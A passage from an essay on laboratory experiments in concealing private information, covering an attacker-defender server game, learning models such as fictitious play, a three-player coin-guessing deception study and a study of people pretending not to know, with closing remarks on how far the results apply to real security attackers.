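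These rates aren't enough to conclude that the players had found the lottery. They overlap with the rates in the two-server game, where leaking that much is a mistake. Players who used a secret about three times in four out of habit could therefore look optimal in the partial-revelation games without having found the lottery. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because use of the secret rose steadily towards the end of the two-server games but fell slightly before the last round of the partial-revelation games.

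The lottery also requires the attacker to commit to one action for the whole contest. The working paper's counts imply that the attacker had repeated the same action throughout in only about 64% of the cases where defenders could look back on at least two earlier moves. Switching gives the defender more evidence about the attacker's type, although in short games the lottery is not the only optimal plan.

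Defenders also made mistakes. In the last round, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide what it knows, so the defender should switch from the general-purpose defence to the specialised one that the earlier moves suggest. Defenders still chose the general-purpose defence in 34% to 39% of their last-round choices. In two-round games, attackers averaged 5.22, well above the theoretical value of 4.5. One side's mistakes can offset the other's, so payoffs close to the theoretical value do not prove that both sides played well.

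### How the players learned

Players who don't follow the optimal strategies may be adjusting by trial and error. Feltovich compared two kinds of learning with the equilibrium prediction. In *reinforcement learning*, a player becomes more likely to repeat actions that have earned high payoffs. In *belief-based learning*, a player uses the opponent's past moves to predict the next one, then chooses a good reply. Feltovich's belief-based model resembles *cautious fictitious play*, which usually picks the best reply but sometimes picks another action.

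Both kinds of learning predict that play will circle the equilibrium much more than move towards it, and the players' behaviour fitted that pattern. Both also described the data better than equilibrium did on almost every measure. Neither was clearly better than the other. Their ranking depended on the measure and, when Feltovich applied them to other published data, on the experiment.

Actions alone may not show how a player learns, because different ways of learning can lead to the same choice. *Voluntary information acquisition in an asymmetric-Information game* (Wen, 2018) therefore let players in a two-stage game choose which past information to look at. Players tended to look up the information a belief-based learner would need. Informed and uninformed players also learned at different speeds.

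Ordinary fictitious play is easy to exploit, as the matching-pennies example showed. If human defenders learn in a similar way, an attacker who knows this could exploit them too. But the attackers in these experiments were learning at the same time as the defenders, so the results do not show how much a well-prepared attacker could win from a human defender. The randomness in cautious fictitious play would also make a defender who used it harder to predict.

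### Misleading play in a guessing game

A later experiment, reported in *Pooling or Fooling* by Feri, Meléndez-Jiménez and colleagues, gave players more time to learn about each other. It used a parlour game for three players. Each player has a 3/4 chance of holding one coin, otherwise holds none, and sees only their own hand. They take turns guessing the total number of coins, and each hears the earlier guesses.

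In the version that rewards hiding, the prize goes to the last player who guesses correctly, or to the first player if everyone is wrong. The first player therefore wants the other two to guess wrong, and in equilibrium its guess must reveal nothing about what it knows. In another version of the experiment, the first correct guess wins, so the first player should reveal what it knows.

The players were 96 undergraduates at the University of Alicante, half of them in each version. They played 20 rounds in the same groups and positions, and saw everyone's coins and guesses after each round. The prize in each round was 100 pesetas, or about 60 cents, and players earned about ten euros on average.

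Feri and colleagues counted a first guess as "fooling" if the player's own hand ruled it out, that is, if a player with a coin guessed 0 or a player without one guessed 3. First players made such guesses in about 25% of rounds in the version that rewards hiding. Their chance of winning was 15 percentage points higher after a fooling guess, and most of that gain came out of the third player's chance.

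Fooling raised the first player's chance of winning by 23 percentage points in the first ten rounds, but by only an estimated 7 points in the last ten, which was not distinguishable from zero. By then the second player had learned to read these guesses, and the second player's chance of winning rose by about 22 points when the first player tried to fool the others.

The totals alone do not establish Feri and colleagues' conclusion that first players often set out to deceive rather than merely hide what they knew. A first player who ignored its hand and chose one of the four possible guesses at random would make a "fooling" guess in exactly 25% of rounds and a "revealing" guess, which adds 2 to its own coins, also in 25%. The observed share of revealing guesses was 22%. Feri and colleagues acknowledge that some guesses they classified as fooling could have been part of a non-revealing strategy.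 Either way, a follower who assumed that the first guess was honest would have been misled.

First players also won more often than the equilibrium predicts, but not necessarily because they were skilled at deception. In the other version, the last player's guesses could not affect who won, yet it beat its predicted winning rate by a similar margin because the others made mistakes.

The coins were drawn again every round, so the first player's earlier coins did not reveal its current ones. The other players had to learn its habits. The fading advantage therefore resembles what happens when a naive learner becomes more careful, rather than when a defender gradually identifies a fixed secret.

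### Pretending not to know

People may leak a secret because they cannot imitate ignorance, or because they do not realise when they should. *Pretending not to know reveals a capacity for model-based self-simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) tested whether 1,001 adults playing Battleship or Hangman online could imitate ignorance. In some games, the players could see the hidden ships or the secret word but were paid to play as though they could not.

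Players who knew the answer were good at pretending they didn't. Battleship players needed about 16 guesses on average whether or not they were pretending. Hangman players overdid it slightly, making 2.8 wrong guesses when pretending and 1.9 when they really did not know the word. But when pretending, they made more wrong guesses for words that would have been harder to find, and the typical number of wrong guesses for each word had a correlation of 0.97 between pretend and real games. Other players who watched replays could not tell who was pretending, although statistical analysis found traces of overacting.

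Many people can hide what they know convincingly when someone tells them to and pays them for it. Feigning ignorance is even easier in the two-server game, because the attacker only has to toss a coin. But nobody tells the attacker to do this, and every feint gives up some immediate gain. The Strasbourg players may therefore have revealed their secret because they misjudged whether hiding it was worth the loss, not because they were unable to hide it, but neither experiment tested this directly.

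### From laboratory players to attackers

None of these experiments shows how people protect one secret over a long contest. The Strasbourg players never had to keep a secret for more than five rounds, and the Alicante players received a new one each round. The players were not trained attackers, they had only a few euros at stake, and the games did not involve security.

The Strasbourg setting also made learning easier for both sides than it usually is in a real attack. The defender learned the attacker's type after every game, so by the last game it could use 19 earlier games to judge how often this attacker feinted. A company may never find out what an intruder wanted. The attacker knew the payoff tables, the rules and what the defender could see, whereas a real intruder may have to guess how long its access will last and whether anyone is reading the logs.

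Experience might teach attackers to hide more. Hiding in the two-server game would take little self-control, because an attacker that has worked out that hiding benefits it can let a random-number generator choose its targets.
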